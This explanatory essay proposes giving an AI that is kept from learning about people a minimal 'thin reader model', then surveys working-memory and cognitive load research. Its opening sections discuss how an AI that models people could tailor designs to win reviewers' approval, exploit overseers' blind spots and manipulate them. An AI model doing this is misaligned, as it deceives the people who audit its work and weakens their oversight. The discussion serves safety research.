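# Specifying readable AI output with a few numbers about human cognitive limits

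## Why a restricted AI would need a description of its reader

A restricted AI is a system that its developers confine to a domain such as mathematics or engineering and deliberately keep from learning about people. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to stop powerful AI systems from causing harm, and its rationale is that a system with little information about people would struggle to deceive them. But people still have to read the proofs or designs it produces, and ideally notice any errors. Without information about its readers, the system has no obvious way to write for them. One possible solution is to give it a very short description of the reader, consisting of a few numbers and a list of familiar concepts, and nothing else about human beings.

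A human model is any representation inside an AI, detailed or not, of how people think, judge or behave. Today's leading language models learn from human text, so they already have detailed knowledge of what people know, how they talk and what they find convincing. A short description of the reader could not replace any of that knowledge. The proposal concerns systems that developers train in some other way.

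Game-playing programs are the nearest existing examples of a restricted AI. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from scratch, and top engines now often play in ways that even strong players cannot fully understand (Carter, 2026, *The Legibility Problem*). Chess players can accept this because the result of the game shows who was right. A restricted AI for science would work on problems whose answers take longer and cost more to check. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems from science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it reasoned about nothing else.

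### The case against human models

Much of the argument for leaving people out comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019). Ramana Kumar worked at DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. They distinguish what people actually want from what people approve of when they have limited information and time. A human model captures what people approve of, which can differ from what they want.

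Their main example is a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers want a very capable AI to design it but aren't certain the AI is safe, so they first test it on invented city data. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision to go ahead with the real city should depend heavily on whether the AI models people. If it doesn't, a design that looks good probably does so because it is good, whereas an AI that models people may produce a design that looks good partly because it was fitted to what reviewers like.

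As a made-up example, suppose half of the candidate designs are good and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the reviewers, they approve its bad designs only by accident, say 10% of them, and 90% of the approved designs are good. If the system has learned what reviewers look for and gets 80% of its bad designs approved, the share of good designs among the approved ones drops to about 53%, although the reviewers have done nothing differently.

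Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as the loss of an independent audit and compare it to an exam, where a student's score is decent evidence of what they know if they studied the material, but evidence of skill at passing exams if they studied only past papers. Restriction does not remove the problem entirely, because engineers who reject bad designs and then debug the system will, over many rounds, tend to keep whichever version gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant regard this pressure as weaker than that inside a system that optimises for approval directly, because it acts less often.

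They also worry about bugs. If developers make a mistake, the system's behaviour will still depend on what it knows, only in ways that nobody intended. A system that has the sign of its objective the wrong way round does less harm if the objective concerns puzzles than if it concerns human preferences. Manipulation is a related danger, since a good psychological model of people would help a faulty system work out which mistakes its overseers are likely to make and which loopholes they will miss. (Kumar and Garrabrant add some more speculative concerns, for instance that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.)

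### What restriction gives up

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge three difficulties. It is unclear how to put a system that does not model people to good use, because somebody has to turn a vague human wish into a precise task without the system's help. Modelling people may also be the best way to perform well on many tasks. Finally, it is probably impossible to keep a system completely ignorant of people. A transit system is for human passengers, so the task of designing one contains information about them, and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it.

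Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, takes that last point further. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (Christiano, 2021) considers withholding information about people from an AI so that it cannot learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. But Christiano expects some information to leak in practice, since human artifacts show which concepts come naturally to humans, and he is uneasy about any safety method that relies on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated learner. He would rather find methods that work even when the AI understands people well.

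Developers may also be unwilling to accept the handicap. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes an AI that understands material objects and technology very well but may model minds only through an approved class of simple models. Christiano comments that it would be shocking if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety, and doubts that they would gain much, because a system that is safe only until it starts thinking about people probably has something deeply wrong with it already.

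Rohin Shah, another safety researcher at DeepMind, raises a different objection, the one that bears most directly on readability. People can give an AI feedback on its results alone, such as whether a protein folds as predicted, or also on its process, rewarding reasoning that seems sound and penalising reasoning that seems devious. Unlike results, which can be fairly independent of people, judgements about reasoning depend on them, at least while nobody has a rule for good reasoning that makes no reference to humans. A system that learns to satisfy its overseers will also learn about them. Developers who want to keep knowledge of people out of the system would therefore have to give up most oversight of its reasoning, and Shah believes that such oversight could make AI a good deal safer.

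Garrabrant, who debated this with Shah in February 2021, agreed that oversight teaches a system about people but favoured a different line of work, restricting what the system thinks about. An overseer who looks inside a system can plausibly learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. It is much harder, and Garrabrant suspects hopeless, to tell whether a system is modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. An overseer therefore has some chance of detecting violations of a ban on all modelling of people. Garrabrant did not insist that such a ban was safer overall, since a system that has to discover for itself how to reason may end up reasoning in alien ways, which is a different danger. Garrabrant concluded only that both dangers deserve work and that few people were working on restriction.

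Shah remained unconvinced, saying that a restricted system might well be the safer choice if it were somewhat smarter than people, but that a vastly smarter one with its own goals would have reasons to learn about people and could do so quickly. On this view, restriction is at best a temporary measure, and Garrabrant did not want to rely on it forever either.

This dispute extends to readability. The usual way to make an AI write clearly is to have people rate its drafts and then train it on the ratings. Those ratings contain information about what people find clear and persuasive, which the developers of a restricted AI want to keep from it. Without ratings, the AI needs another source of knowledge about its readers, and the obvious candidate is a description that developers write in advance and can inspect in full.

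### Correct output that nobody can read

In mathematics, computers can do part of the reader's job. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been exhaustively checked, usually by software such as Lean, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. An AI system using Lean could therefore produce results that people have good reason to trust but could not realistically read.

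This has already happened. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No explanatory paper came with it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge wrote of being unable to produce anything readable and put the written version at 60,000 pages. Two months before the release, Anthropic had reported a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics.

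The checks on the Riemann proof establish that the code proves the statement, but they do not explain the proof (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard put it more bluntly: "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Claude is not a restricted AI and has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so a rich model of humans does not guarantee readable output. However, Alpöge's own account suggests that nobody tried very hard to keep the proof short.

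Computer-verified proofs still need human readers, partly because software cannot fully do every check. The Lean and Mathlib communities list four checks, and software can do most of the work for three: that the code compiles, that it proves the intended formal statement, and that the proof is valid. The fourth is that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had to read the statement to check this. They had done so before the proof appeared, because the problem was famous. A restricted AI working on new problems would often need new definitions that experts had not already vetted, and an engineering design involves many requirements that nobody has written in a formal language.

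Requiring output to be readable seems to reintroduce a reference to people. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and the 17 million lines do not meet that definition. Even without that definition, legibility depends on the reader as well as the text, because an output is legible when its intended readers can follow it and notice when it is wrong. Carter adds that legibility is a matter of degree, and that an AI may reach its results through concepts that do not map onto human ones. A system that aims at legibility therefore needs something to stand in for the reader, and it is an open question how minimal that stand-in can be.

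### The thin reader model

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on AI systems that carry out limited orders, lists as unsolved the problem of how an AI could explain things to its programmers without searching for whatever output they would feel explains them best. Such a search would favor explanations that satisfy the programmers, whether or not they are true. Given a fixed description of the reader, the system would instead search for output that meets limits that do not depend on anyone's reaction. For a behaviorist genie, this description would be one of the approved simple models of a mind.

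A thin reader model describes the reader by a few parameters and nothing else:

- The memory limit is the number of items that a reader can handle at once in working memory, the small store where a person keeps and manipulates information for a few seconds. An item may be a chunk, meaning a group of elements that the reader already knows as a unit. Psychologists disagree somewhat about the right number.
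- The concept library is the list of terms, definitions and results that the reader is assumed to know.
- The step length is how much inference may lie between one stated line and the next.

A small theorem shows how these work. Adding 1 to the product of any four consecutive whole numbers gives a perfect square. Suppose the memory limit is three items and the library contains three rules from school algebra: reordering factors, multiplying out two brackets, and a² + 2a + 1 = (a + 1)². Each line may use one of these rules, and swapping an expression for its agreed name doesn't count as using a rule.

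A short proof would be: "n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)², as one sees by multiplying out both sides." This is correct and complete, but a reader who wants to verify it has to do four multiplications and then match five coefficients. It breaks the limit on step length, and anyone who tries it without paper will break the memory limit as well. The same result in smaller steps looks like this:

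1. Let m stand for n² + 3n.
2. The outer two numbers multiply to n(n + 3) = n² + 3n, which is m.
3. The inner two multiply to (n + 1)(n + 2) = n² + 3n + 2, which is m + 2.
4. So the product of all four is m(m + 2).
5. Adding 1 gives m² + 2m + 1.
6. That equals (m + 1)², a perfect square.

Line 4 is the most demanding because the reader needs three items: the results of lines 2 and 3 and the product that combines them. The letter m keeps the count low by turning a longer expression into a single chunk. A simple program could check all of these limits by counting, without any information about what people enjoy or believe. The check would still depend on human judgement, since somebody chose the library and decided not to count renaming. Even these few settings would reveal something about people to the system, if only that their memory is small.

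If a system kept to such limits, readers could probably follow each line. That improves on the short version, but it doesn't ensure that they understand the whole proof. Someone could verify all six lines and still not know why the proof pairs the outer numbers with each other and the inner numbers with each other. The reason is that both pairs add up to 2n + 3, so their products differ by a constant, but nothing in the parameters requires a system to mention this.

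A reader who can follow every line may still miss an error. A seventh line might read, "The product is therefore 1 less than a square, so it cannot be a square itself." It uses familiar words, involves few items and takes one small step, but it is false. When n is 0, the product is 0, and both 0 and 1 are squares. A reader who has just agreed with six easy lines may well agree with this one. Lean would reject it, but an argument about a bridge or a transit system has no such checker, so the independent audit depends on readers noticing errors. Smooth, easy prose may make them less likely to notice.

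## Laboratory measurements of how much a person can hold and relate at once

The proof about four consecutive numbers assumed that the reader can hold at most three items in memory, a limit chosen for convenience. A developer setting this limit for real readers would want a value that holds for most adults and most kinds of material. Psychologists have been looking for one since the 1950s and have a rough figure of three to five items. But they get this figure only under rather special conditions, and what counts as one item depends on what the person already knows.

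### From seven to four

The best-known number is still seven. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed two kinds of experiment that happened to give similar results. In one, people heard a single tone and had to identify it from a known set. They never confused two or three tones but often made mistakes with five or more, and they could reliably sort tones into only about six classes, however many the set contained. Across simple qualities, including loudness, saltiness and the size of squares, the average was about 6.5 classes, with a range from 3 to 15. Listeners judged one tone at a time, so these experiments did not require them to hold several things in mind.

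The other kind of experiment measured memory span, the longest list that someone can repeat straight after hearing it. Span depends mainly on the number of items and much less on how much information each one contains. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each, and about five words drawn from a list of a thousand, which carry about 10 bits each. Miller had expected span to be a fixed amount of information, in which case someone who can repeat seven decimal digits, at about 3.3 bits each, would manage only two or three such words. He called the items chunks, and suspected that seven appeared in both kinds of experiment by coincidence, so his paper doesn't really argue for the limit of seven that people usually cite it for.

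Seven is also too high as a measure of memory alone. People who have to repeat a list usually remember more of it by rehearsing it silently or grouping the items. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, collected experiments that make rehearsal and grouping difficult. In some, participants see a large array too briefly to rehearse it, or hear a list while attending to something else. In others, they repeat a single word aloud throughout the task, which interferes with silent rehearsal. Cowan also looked for sudden drops in performance as the number of items grew, and for indirect signs of a limit, such as people naming members of a category in bursts of about four.

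Across these methods, the average was three to five chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments by Chen and Cowan that provide some of the best evidence that the limit applies to chunks. People who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or pairs of words they had learned together beforehand, so they recalled about twice as many words with pairs.

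This agreement is impressive, though it depends partly on Cowan's rules about which experiments count. Cowan excluded tasks in which people must work on the items while storing them, because intermediate results also take up room, and tasks in which the material stays in view, because people can recall some of it and go back for more. Someone reading a proof has to reason about the items while storing them but can also look back at the page, so four chunks is at best an indirect estimate of what a line of a proof may contain.

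Capacity also depends on the type of material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of about eight digits, six concrete words, four to five colours and only one or two shaded cubes. Rehearsal probably explains some of the advantage for digits and words, but not the difference between colours and cubes, which are both visual. An engineering drawing may well be closer to the cubes. Three to five is still a respectable estimate, and researchers met in November 2024 to discuss work inspired by Cowan's theory, according to the British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory*.

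### Relating items and storing them

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, measured a task's difficulty by how many things a person must relate in one step. "Larger than" relates two things, addition relates three (two numbers and their sum), and a proportion such as 3/4 = 9/12 relates four. They proposed that adults can handle about one four-part relation at a time, though this limit is soft, and that this capacity is partly separate from storage. For example, someone can keep a seven-digit phone number in mind without relating any digit to another.

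Halford, Baker, McCredden and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested this with statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, two variables interact if people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones and this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. If the size of this difference depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction has three variables, and if that in turn depends on whether the cake is low in fat, it has four. To describe the whole pattern correctly, a person has to consider the variables together.

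Thirty academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all of whom already knew how to read this kind of graphed data, completed verbal descriptions to match bar graphs. The researchers tried to keep the amount of reading constant by comparing a pair of three-variable problems with a single four-variable problem, which had the same total number of bars. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three variables to four, and with five variables the participants did no better than chance.

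Participants also seem to have noticed that they were struggling. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release about the experiment, reports that their confidence fell along with their accuracy and that they made comments such as "I just lost track." This is mildly encouraging for legibility, since readers who know they are lost can stop and ask for a better explanation. Outside the laboratory, however, people may not stop. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task, leave out part of the problem and so make the wrong decision.

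The finding that trained academics failed with five variables comes from a small group and one type of graph. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave 86 students a similar task with interactions. About a fifth fewer students got both answers right on a four-variable problem than on a pair of three-variable problems, but at least half still got the four-variable problem right. In another of their experiments, 220 students had to put letters in order from clues such as B < G and G > K, with no time limit and no notes. Scores were almost the same with three letters (9.66 out of 10) as with four (9.52).

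This is probably because a person can build an ordering one letter at a time, whereas an interaction is hard to split up. The number of variables in a problem doesn't capture this difference. A useful memory parameter would have to count the things a reader must still consider together after splitting the problem as far as possible. This is similar to what cognitive load theory, an account of how instruction overloads learners, calls element interactivity.

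Counting premises has a similar weakness. *What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* reports that adding a third premise hurt accuracy more when each premise compared people on two traits at once, as in "Henry is more organized and less helpful than Brian". Grammar can also add difficulty. The sentence "The nurse that the doctor that the patient sued trained left" has eleven familiar words and mentions only three people, yet most readers will need to reread it to see who trained whom. In *Relational processing and working memory capacity in comprehension of relative clause sentences*, Andrews, Birney and Halford investigated whether sentences of roughly this type are difficult because of the number of noun–verb relations a reader has to work out.

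Some developers already use Halford's number. *An alternative to the black box*, a 2022 paper on computer-generated scheduling strategies, cites the four-variable limit as a reason to allow a decision tree only three variables beyond the first. The paper treats logic with more than four variables as incomprehensible, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. A decision tree also lets the reader follow one branch at a time, so it is more like the ordering task than the cake task.

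### Fixed slots or a shared resource

Psychologists disagree about what happens when someone exceeds the limit, even for simple storage. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, a 2024 paper on computer models of memory, describes the two main positions. On the slots view, memory has a fixed number of places, roughly four, and each holds one item precisely. Any further items are lost, and people asked about them can only guess. On the resource view, memory has no maximum number of items, but all items share a limited resource, so each becomes less precise as more are added.

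Much of the evidence for slots comes from vision. Luck and Vogel (1997) briefly showed people some coloured squares, then showed them again about a second later, sometimes with one colour changed. People were nearly perfect with up to three squares and did worse as the number rose from four. They remembered objects with several features about as well as objects with one, which suggested that memory stores whole objects. Zhang and Luck (2008) asked people to pick the remembered colour from a colour wheel and measured how far off each answer was. Beyond about three items, the answers stopped getting less precise and random guesses became more common.

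Bays and Husain (2008) found instead that memory for the position and orientation of objects became less precise as soon as a second item was added, and that precision kept falling smoothly with more items, with no break at four. People also remembered an object more precisely if they were about to move their eyes to it, and remembered the others less well, as one would expect if the objects shared a limited resource.

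Researchers have continued to disagree since then. Adam, Vogel and Awh (2017) asked people to report all six items from a display in any order, and the last few answers were often indistinguishable from guesses, which counts against the idea that people keep some trace of every item. But Schurgin, Wixted and Brady (2020) showed that a model with no separate guessing state can fit this type of data well, once it allows for how similar different colours look to people. A third family of theories, in which items in memory interfere with each other, may fit the evidence for words best. In 2024, *Adaptive chunking* still called the nature of the limit controversial, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* asked whether the right number is four, seven or dependent on what one counts. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled the matter.

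In a thin reader model, the meaning of the parameter depends on how this dispute is resolved. Suppose a reader has just met six unfamiliar facts and the next line relies on two of them. If the reader has four slots and fills them at random, the chance that both facts are still there is 4/6 × 3/5, or 40%. With four facts or fewer, it would be 100%. On this view, four facts is a real threshold, and a system that stays within it prevents the reader from losing a fact the next line needs.

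On the resource view, error grows with the number of items, with no abrupt change at four. In the simplest version, the variance of the error is proportional to the number of items, so the typical error is twice as large with four items as with one, and three times as large with nine. A developer would have to decide how much error is acceptable before setting a limit. Even for the same reader, the limit could reasonably be higher for a casual explanation than for a safety check on a bridge.

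Neither view transfers easily to proofs, because most of these experiments tested memory for colours and angles, which can be slightly wrong, whereas the direction of an inequality is either right or wrong. Experiments with words are more helpful. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) reports two experiments in which people remembered word lists of different lengths and were then tested on one word. As the lists got longer, people increasingly confused the correct word with others from the same list, but they very rarely chose a word that was not on it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged. Oberauer analysed the results with two models, one based on discrete memory states and the other on continuous strength. In both, longer lists harmed memory for where each word belonged but not memory for the words themselves.

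This finding is useful because it does not depend on how the debate about slots is resolved. It also suggests that an overloaded reader of a proof would probably remember that there were two constants and an upper bound, but might attach the bound to the wrong constant. If the proof itself contained that mistake, they could easily miss it.

### Why a chunk has no fixed size

These numbers are all counts of chunks, and the size of a chunk depends on the person. Cowan gives the example of the string "fbicbsibmirs". Someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS in it has four chunks to remember instead of twelve separate letters.

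Training can greatly increase the number of digits a person can repeat. Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980), in *Acquisition of a memory skill*, followed a student whose span rose from 7 digits to 79 over more than 230 hours of practice. He was a keen long-distance runner and remembered groups of three or four digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the record for the mile. He then combined these groups into larger ones. When the researchers switched from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six, so the training does not seem to have increased his underlying memory capacity.

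Chess players show the same effect with material they care about. In *Perception in chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed players a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good club player about 8 and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared. The study had only three players, and later work found that experts keep a small advantage even on random boards, but the main result has held up well. Gobet and Simon, cited by Cowan, found that expert players differ from others in the size of their chunks, not the number.

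Some researchers have tried to define chunks more precisely by treating chunking as data compression. Brady, Konkle and Alvarez (2009) showed people displays in which certain colours usually appeared together. With practice, people remembered about five colours instead of about three, and the gain vanished when the researchers removed the pattern. Mathy and Feldman (2012) defined a chunk as a unit in the shortest possible code for the material. For example, the digits 2 3 4 5 8 7 6 reduce to a run up from 2 and a run down from 8. Their participants could hold about three or four such units, which came to about seven digits in lists with an ordinary amount of pattern. That would explain both well-known estimates of memory capacity, about four chunks and about seven items.

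Compression cannot simply mean fitting items into a fixed number of bits, because by Miller's figures people hold roughly 9 bits of binary digits and 50 bits of words. It depends on a code people already know, and they have years of practice with words but very little with binary digits. Norris and Kalm (2021) argue that people sometimes store the original items uncompressed, and that a chunk in long-term memory helps them reconstruct the items once the trace has faded.

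Whichever account is right, a limit of four chunks is undefined unless we specify what the reader knows. One could write the limit as c(x, L) ≤ 4, where c(x, L) is the smallest number of entries from the concept library L that a reader needs in order to represent the material x. To a mathematician, "finite abelian group" may be a single chunk. Someone who has just learned the definition may have to think of seven: a set, its finiteness, an operation and four rules for the operation. The same text can therefore be within the limit for the mathematician and exceed it for the beginner. So the memory limit and the concept library are two parts of one parameter, and the library is by far the larger part.

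When a system invents names to get around the limit, as the proof about four consecutive numbers did with m, the names help less than they should. An experiment by Sidney Smith, which Miller describes, shows why. Smith taught 20 people to group binary digits and rename each group, so that 101 became 5. They studied the method for five or ten minutes, until they said they understood it. Their spans improved, but by less than Smith had predicted, and the shortfall was greater for larger groups. Miller argued that the translation must be almost automatic, or people lose the next group while they are still translating the last one. After a lot of practice, Smith himself could repeat about 40 binary digits.

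A definition that appeared two lines ago is therefore not yet a proper chunk, even if the reader has understood it. A checker that counts every new name as one item will underestimate the load. The model would need a rule for how much practice turns a name into a chunk, or at least a cap on how many new names may be in use at once. Cowan adds that when people form a chunk on the spot, they must hold all its parts in mind at once, so a new chunk should not contain more than about four old ones.

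Chunking also hides the relations inside a chunk. Halford and colleagues describe conceptual chunking, in which a person treats a relation between several things as a single thing. Speed, for instance, relates distance and time, but a driver can think of it as one number on a dial. This saves effort, but to work out what happens to the speed if the distance doubles and the time triples, the driver has to unpack the chunk again. A reader checking a proof for errors also has to unpack chunks, and may then have to relate more things at once than they can, even though the text as written was within the limit.

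### Differences between people

Cowan's average is three to five chunks, but individual adults range from about two to about six. Children have less capacity. In a later experiment, Cowan and colleagues asked people to remember coloured shapes and estimated that seven- and eight-year-olds held about 1.5 of them, while older children and college students held about 3. Older adults generally do worse than young ones on tests of working memory. Halford's participants were academics who already knew how to read the graphs, so four variables is probably too high an estimate for the general public.

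The obvious response is to choose a low setting, even though some readers could have handled more. The computer scientists Manuel Blum and Santosh Vempala do something like this when they assume a memory of two or three chunks in their formal model of human calculation. A low setting deals with much of the variation in how much readers can store, and it is the sensible choice if its drawbacks are small.

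A lower limit can make an argument much longer, though. An argument that combines 64 separate facts into one conclusion needs 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 steps, in three levels, if each step may combine four items. If each step may combine only two, it needs 63 steps in six levels. Each step is easier, but the reader has to keep track of three times as many intermediate results. Some material also cannot be split. An interaction between four variables still involves all four even if the system may mention only two at a time, so a system with a limit of two would have to leave the interaction out, simplify it or hide part of it inside a chunk.

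A low memory limit helps even less with differences in knowledge, which are much larger. Capacity varies among adults by a factor of about three, whereas the runner increased his digit span elevenfold with no sign that his capacity had changed. A limit of two chunks does little to help a reader who sees seven items where the system has counted one. A cautious developer would probably help readers more by assuming a smaller concept library than by lowering the memory limit from four to three.

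## Cognitive load research on learners and readers

Assuming a smaller concept library also has a drawback, because explanations that help beginners can make more knowledgeable people learn less. Educational psychologists have measured this effect in research on cognitive load theory, which John Sweller and others have developed since the 1980s to work out how to design lessons and textbooks for learners' limited working memory. This research provides extensive evidence on how a memory limit should shape explanations, although most of it concerns students learning a topic, not reviewers deciding whether a design is sound.

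### Counting elements that interact

Sweller distinguishes intrinsic load, which comes from the material, from extraneous load, which comes from the way an author presents it. The two add up, so a clumsy presentation does little harm when the material is easy but a lot when the material alone nearly fills working memory.

Both depend on element interactivity, the number of elements a learner must consider together. Learning chemical symbols is hard work, but the interactivity is low because someone can learn that Na means sodium without thinking about Cl. Interactivity is higher when a novice solves 3x = 9 by writing 3x = 9, then 3x/3 = 9/3, then x = 3. These lines contain four, eight and three symbols, and load theorists count all 15 as interacting for the novice, because dividing by 3 makes sense only to someone who also considers the 3 in front of the x and the aim of getting x alone.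 An expert remembers the whole procedure as a unit, so the count is one.

Most children learn to solve such equations, even though 15 elements is far more than the four or so chunks a person can hold in memory at once. Load theorists explain that a written solution lets a novice look at a few elements at a time and ignore the rest. The count includes everything someone must eventually connect to understand the solution, so a developer can't compare it directly with a limit on what a reader can hold in mind at one moment.

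The counting is also rather arbitrary. Load theorists count 28 elements for solving a/b = c, but they treat ab/b as one element when it first appears and as four symbols shortly afterwards. Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller counted four interacting elements in memorising the formula for the area of a parallelogram. A year later they counted only one in memorising the much longer formula for sin(A + B), reasoning that a student can memorise its parts separately. Ngu and Phan (2016) count lines instead of symbols, and distinguish lines that state an equation from lines that carry out an operation. By that method 3x = 9 has about three elements, not 15. A program could apply any of these rules, but somebody would have to choose one first, and the right limit would depend on the choice.

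### Worked examples and split attention

The theory's best-known prediction is that novices learn more from reading worked solutions than from solving the same problems themselves. Someone solving an unfamiliar problem has to think about the current state, the goal and the possible moves, and doesn't know until the end which steps were useful. A worked solution shows the useful steps, so the learner doesn't have to search for them. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies and found an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, which puts the average student who had worked examples at about the 68th percentile of the comparison group.

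The benefit to students was smaller in studies that also prompted them to explain the steps to themselves, even though one might expect such prompts to help by making students read more critically. It was also smaller when some or all of the examples contained mistakes. The evidence as a whole supports writing out the steps of an argument, but it doesn't show how long each step should be.

Layout also affects cognitive load. In a typical geometry exercise, the text under a diagram mentions angle ABC and angle DBE, and the student has to find each angle before following the argument. Load theorists count about eight elements in one such exercise, most of them due to searching, but only two if each step is written inside the diagram. They call the effect of this extra load the split-attention effect. In four experiments by Sweller and Chandler (1994) with students learning to use computer programs,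 split attention had large effects when the elements of the material interacted and none when students could learn them one by one. The same was true of redundancy, the harm done by giving learners information they don't need.

A proof that cites "the bound in Lemma 2" four pages after the lemma makes the reader search in much the same way, and none of the three parameters in the thin reader model would reflect this problem. A developer could easily add the distance between a reference and its target as a fourth parameter, because a program can measure it without any information about people. Restating every earlier result where the proof uses it would avoid the search, but readers who remember those results would have to read them again.

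### Why one setting cannot serve all readers

Redundancy is one explanation of the expertise reversal effect, in which help that benefits novices hinders experts. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment by Oksa and colleagues (2010) with extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned better from a version with a modern translation and notes on every line than from the original text alone. Shakespeare experts did better with the original, perhaps because the annotated version made them compare each note with what they already knew.

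In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 studies of the expertise reversal effect, with almost 6,000 participants. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports their main results. Strong support improved learning by 0.505 standard deviations among people with little prior knowledge and reduced it by 0.428 among people with a lot. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, so it may well be strong among the engineers and mathematicians who would review a restricted AI's output.

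If half of the readers are novices and half are experts, going from weak to strong support would change the average result by (0.505 − 0.428)/2, or about 0.04 standard deviations. This calculation is crude, since the spread of scores may differ between the two groups. The change would help one half of the readers and harm the other half nearly as much, but a developer who looked only at the average could conclude that the setting hardly matters.

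Not every study finds a reversal. In *Managing cognitive load during complex learning*, 160 people solved systems of equations with the help of either full solutions or partial ones that they had to complete. Partial solutions worked better on easy problems and full solutions on difficult ones, whether people knew a lot or a little. However, the experiment compared people who scored in the top and bottom thirds on a test, and these groups may have differed less in knowledge than novices and real experts do. In *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021) analysed 8,776 effect sizes and found that prior knowledge only weakly predicts how much people gain from instruction, although results varied widely between studies.

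Still, the average effects are large enough that a single concept library and step length would serve some readers badly. A system could test each reader and adapt to them, but it would then collect information about individual people, which its developers want to avoid. The developers could instead run the test themselves and tell the system only which of several libraries to use. Alternatively, the system could write out every step and let readers hide the ones they don't need. This requires no information about them, but they may hide the step that contains the error.

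### How far to trust the theory

A common criticism of cognitive load theory is that nobody can measure load independently of the results it is supposed to explain. Researchers often ask learners to rate their mental effort, but a single rating can't separate intrinsic from extraneous load. Explanations also tend to come after the fact. If a new layout improves test scores, researchers can say it reduced extraneous load, and if it doesn't, they can say the material was too easy or the students knew too much. The theory has also included a third kind of load, germane load, the effort that contributes to learning, which let researchers classify extra effort as good or bad after seeing the scores.

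Load theorists reply that they can count elements before an experiment, using the materials and an estimate of what the students know. They concede that the counts are rough and that small differences between them are unlikely to have visible effects, so most of their experiments compare materials with very different counts. They also argue that the alternatives are worse, since only two of the 24 definitions of task complexity that Liu and Li (2012) identified refer to what the person already knows.

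This is a reasonable defence for a teacher choosing between a lesson with two interacting elements and one with 28. It doesn't help much with a memory limit, where the developer needs to distinguish three items from four or five. The 2025 meta-analysis strengthens the theory somewhat, since a reversal is a riskier prediction than a general benefit. But Learning & the Brain mentions a motivational explanation, that strong support leaves experts with too little autonomy, and the reversal alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

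### Nested clauses in legal texts

Within a sentence, counting is less arbitrary, because grammar determines which words belong together. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with nine other genres in a collection of about 10 million words. Contracts contained far more passive verbs, rare jargon, unusual capitalisation and clauses nested in the middle of other clauses. In two experiments with 184 people, readers recalled and understood less of excerpts with these features than of excerpts without them, and nested clauses harmed recall the most.

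An article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences gives an example from the paper. A sentence about severance pay starts with "any payment or benefit by the Company" and then defines a term for 22 words before the verb. The clearer version finishes the sentence first and defines the term in separate sentences. Replacing rare words such as "lessee" with common ones such as "tenant" also helped, but passive verbs and capital letters did not make the texts harder to understand. In the thin reader model, a limit on nesting would belong with the memory limit, and the concept library handles rare words.

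The team then gave the same tasks to 105 lawyers, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. Non-lawyers had recalled about 38% of the legal versions and 45–50% of the plain ones. Another article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that lawyers recalled about 45% of the legal versions and over 50% of the plain ones. So lawyers recalled about as much of the legal versions as non-lawyers did of the plain ones.

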